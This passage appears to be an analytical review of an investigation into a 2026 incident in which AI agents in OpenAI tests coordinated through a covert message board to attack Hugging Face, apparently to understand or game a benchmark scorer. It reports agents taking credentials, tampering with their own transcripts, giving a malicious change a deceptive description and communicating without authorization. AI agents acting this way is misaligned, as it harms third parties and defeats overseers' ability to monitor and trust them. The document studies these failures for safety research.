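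The resulting tree shows how instructions traveled but not how much they affected what agents did. Many agents were already working on the same projects, and others took the lead in the attack. To estimate influence, an AI analyst rated how much each message changed what its reader did. On the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 percent of all messages and files concerned the attack, compared with about 90 percent of the messages rated highly important. These ratings are more informative than message counts, but they depend on the analyst's guess about what the reader would have done without the message.

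The agents could probably have communicated without the board's founder. Other agents had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier, without the founder's knowledge. OpenAI had also erased an older board on 6 July, and new ones appeared the day after the tests resumed. As with the deleted database table, removing one contributor would have left another in place. The agents didn't need the old messages to start new boards, although the main model had trained while the older board existed and may have learned the habit then.

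### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* likewise described the attack as an attempt to steal a benchmark's answers. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues' best argument is that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and come to believe that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. Stealing the answers would not have solved that problem. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Their days of collective effort rested on a false belief, and reading the scorer's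 code would not have revealed that they held it.

The direct evidence comes from an AI analyst's reading of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
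| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were testing | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons were almost equally common, so the table alone is not enough to reject the earlier account. The analyst also assigned each agent a primary motive, choosing the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. If a quarter of the first group belonged in the second, the two groups would be equal. Mislabeling on that scale is quite possible, because Wijk and colleagues found these motives hard to tell apart and had no time to inspect the labels carefully.

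The sample also contains little information about how the attack began. The agent that founded the board prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials to get a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks.

All these motives come from what the agents wrote as they worked. The agents were often frank about cheating, but the reasons they gave may not be what caused their actions.

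### An AI analyst that also took part

One person would need more than 30 working years to read all 1,300 transcripts if each were only a million tokens long, and many were several times longer. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, too many to check in full.

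The investigators caught several serious errors. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had deliberately given a malicious change a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary didn't make the deception clear.

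Searches for particular behaviors were also unreliable. A search for agents that considered alerting people returned ten cases, but only three to six were real. By one narrow standard, at least 20 percent of agents were interested in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50 percent, but they used looser criteria that included some other kinds of tampering.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an analyst lying but were not confident they would have noticed one. Using a second model from another developer would reduce this risk. Investigators could also plant 50 known examples of a behavior in copies of the transcripts and count how many the analyst finds. If it finds only 40, its report that a behavior never occurred deserves less trust, especially as real examples may be harder to spot than planted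 ones.

### Limits on access

The team spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the analysis covered only the period OpenAI had asked for. The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether safeguards were effective, how well OpenAI investigated, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

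OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, these restrictions left out nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and that worry about discouraging future investigations affected some drafting decisions.

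They could not query the model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. So they could not change a message and see whether an agent still joined.

The records were also imperfect because agents had altered some of what appeared in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but a more skillful change might leave no sign. Their search missed at least one known case, so the true number is probably higher.

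*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) notes that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions. Matching these to the transcripts one by one might reveal actions that the transcripts omit or misstate.

### OpenAI's own explanation

OpenAI published a technical report on the same day. Wijk and colleagues had not seen it beforehand, but their work had informed it, so any agreement between the two accounts is not fully independent confirmation.

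The accounts differ on motive. OpenAI kept to the earlier explanation that the agents wanted to find solutions online. The accounts also seem to differ on which records were altered. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, while Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These statements can both be true if the transcripts are separate from those logs, but neither account establishes whether they are.

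According to OpenAI, agents in training were already leaving each other notes in the same shared software in May. In one training run behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool. That is plausible, but a rise during training does not show which part of the training caused it. Training a comparable model without the tool would be a better test.

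OpenAI's staff also had warnings. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes these missed signals. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) adds that the postmortem leaves open what standards and controls the industry should adopt. As in Halpern's forest fire example, the causes an account can identify depend on the variables it includes, so an account limited to the agents' behavior cannot identify the staff's decision as a cause.

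### Causal claims without a rerun

The main findings rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board | Count of agents found in transcripts | The search may have missed some |
| They sent over 70,000 messages and files | Count, plus an estimate for unsorted entries | A count based on transcripts gave about 110,000, probably including failed posts |
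| About 700 joined the attack | Count of an AI analyst's labels | The label also covers preparation, such as looking for credentials |
| They mainly wanted to understand the scorer | Reading of stated reasoning | Investigators did not carefully check the labels |
| They rarely tried to deceive people | Reading of stated reasoning | Searches can miss rare cases |
| Impossible tasks led agents to the board | Causal claim, no rerun | Agents with unsolved tasks may also have run longer |
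| The group did things no agent could do alone | Causal claim, mostly without a rerun | No comparison with isolated agents given equal resources |

There is strong evidence that impossible tasks were associated with discussion on the board. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. But OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. An agent that can't solve its task has more time to find other agents, so the effects of impossibility and running time are hard to separate.

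Part of the claim about the group can be checked without a rerun. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so after that, only other agents can use what it learned about the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to provide this information. Nobody has tested whether a single agent with much more time could have carried out the attack.

One event resembled an intervention. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and activity on the board fell sharply. All eleven agents that an AI analyst had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day, but so were many ordinary participants, so the drop does not show how much the coordinators mattered.

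After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary tests in which agents used the software and instructions from its products. With this setup, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100. The tests are useful evidence about prevention, but they changed several things at once, and OpenAI does not name the model it tested. They also don't show whether a large group of agents would still organize itself.

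OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Running the system on the old transcripts can show whether it raises an alert, but not whether staff would have stopped the agents, which they did not do after the alert of 27 June.

A direct test would need the main model and a sealed copy of the environment, with a simulated Hugging Face. Researchers could remove the impossible tasks in some runs, or tell the agents truthfully how the scorer works. Because the agents in a run influence each other, ten runs with 1,200 agents each would give ten independent observations, not 12,000.

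A test that uses less compute would restart individual agents from the moment they first read the board, with and without the messages about Hugging Face. Running each version 20 times for 50 agents would take 2,000 short runs. The results would show how much those messages affected the decision to join, but not whether some other agent would have started the attack without the board. In May, an agent on an unrelated training task had already used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file.
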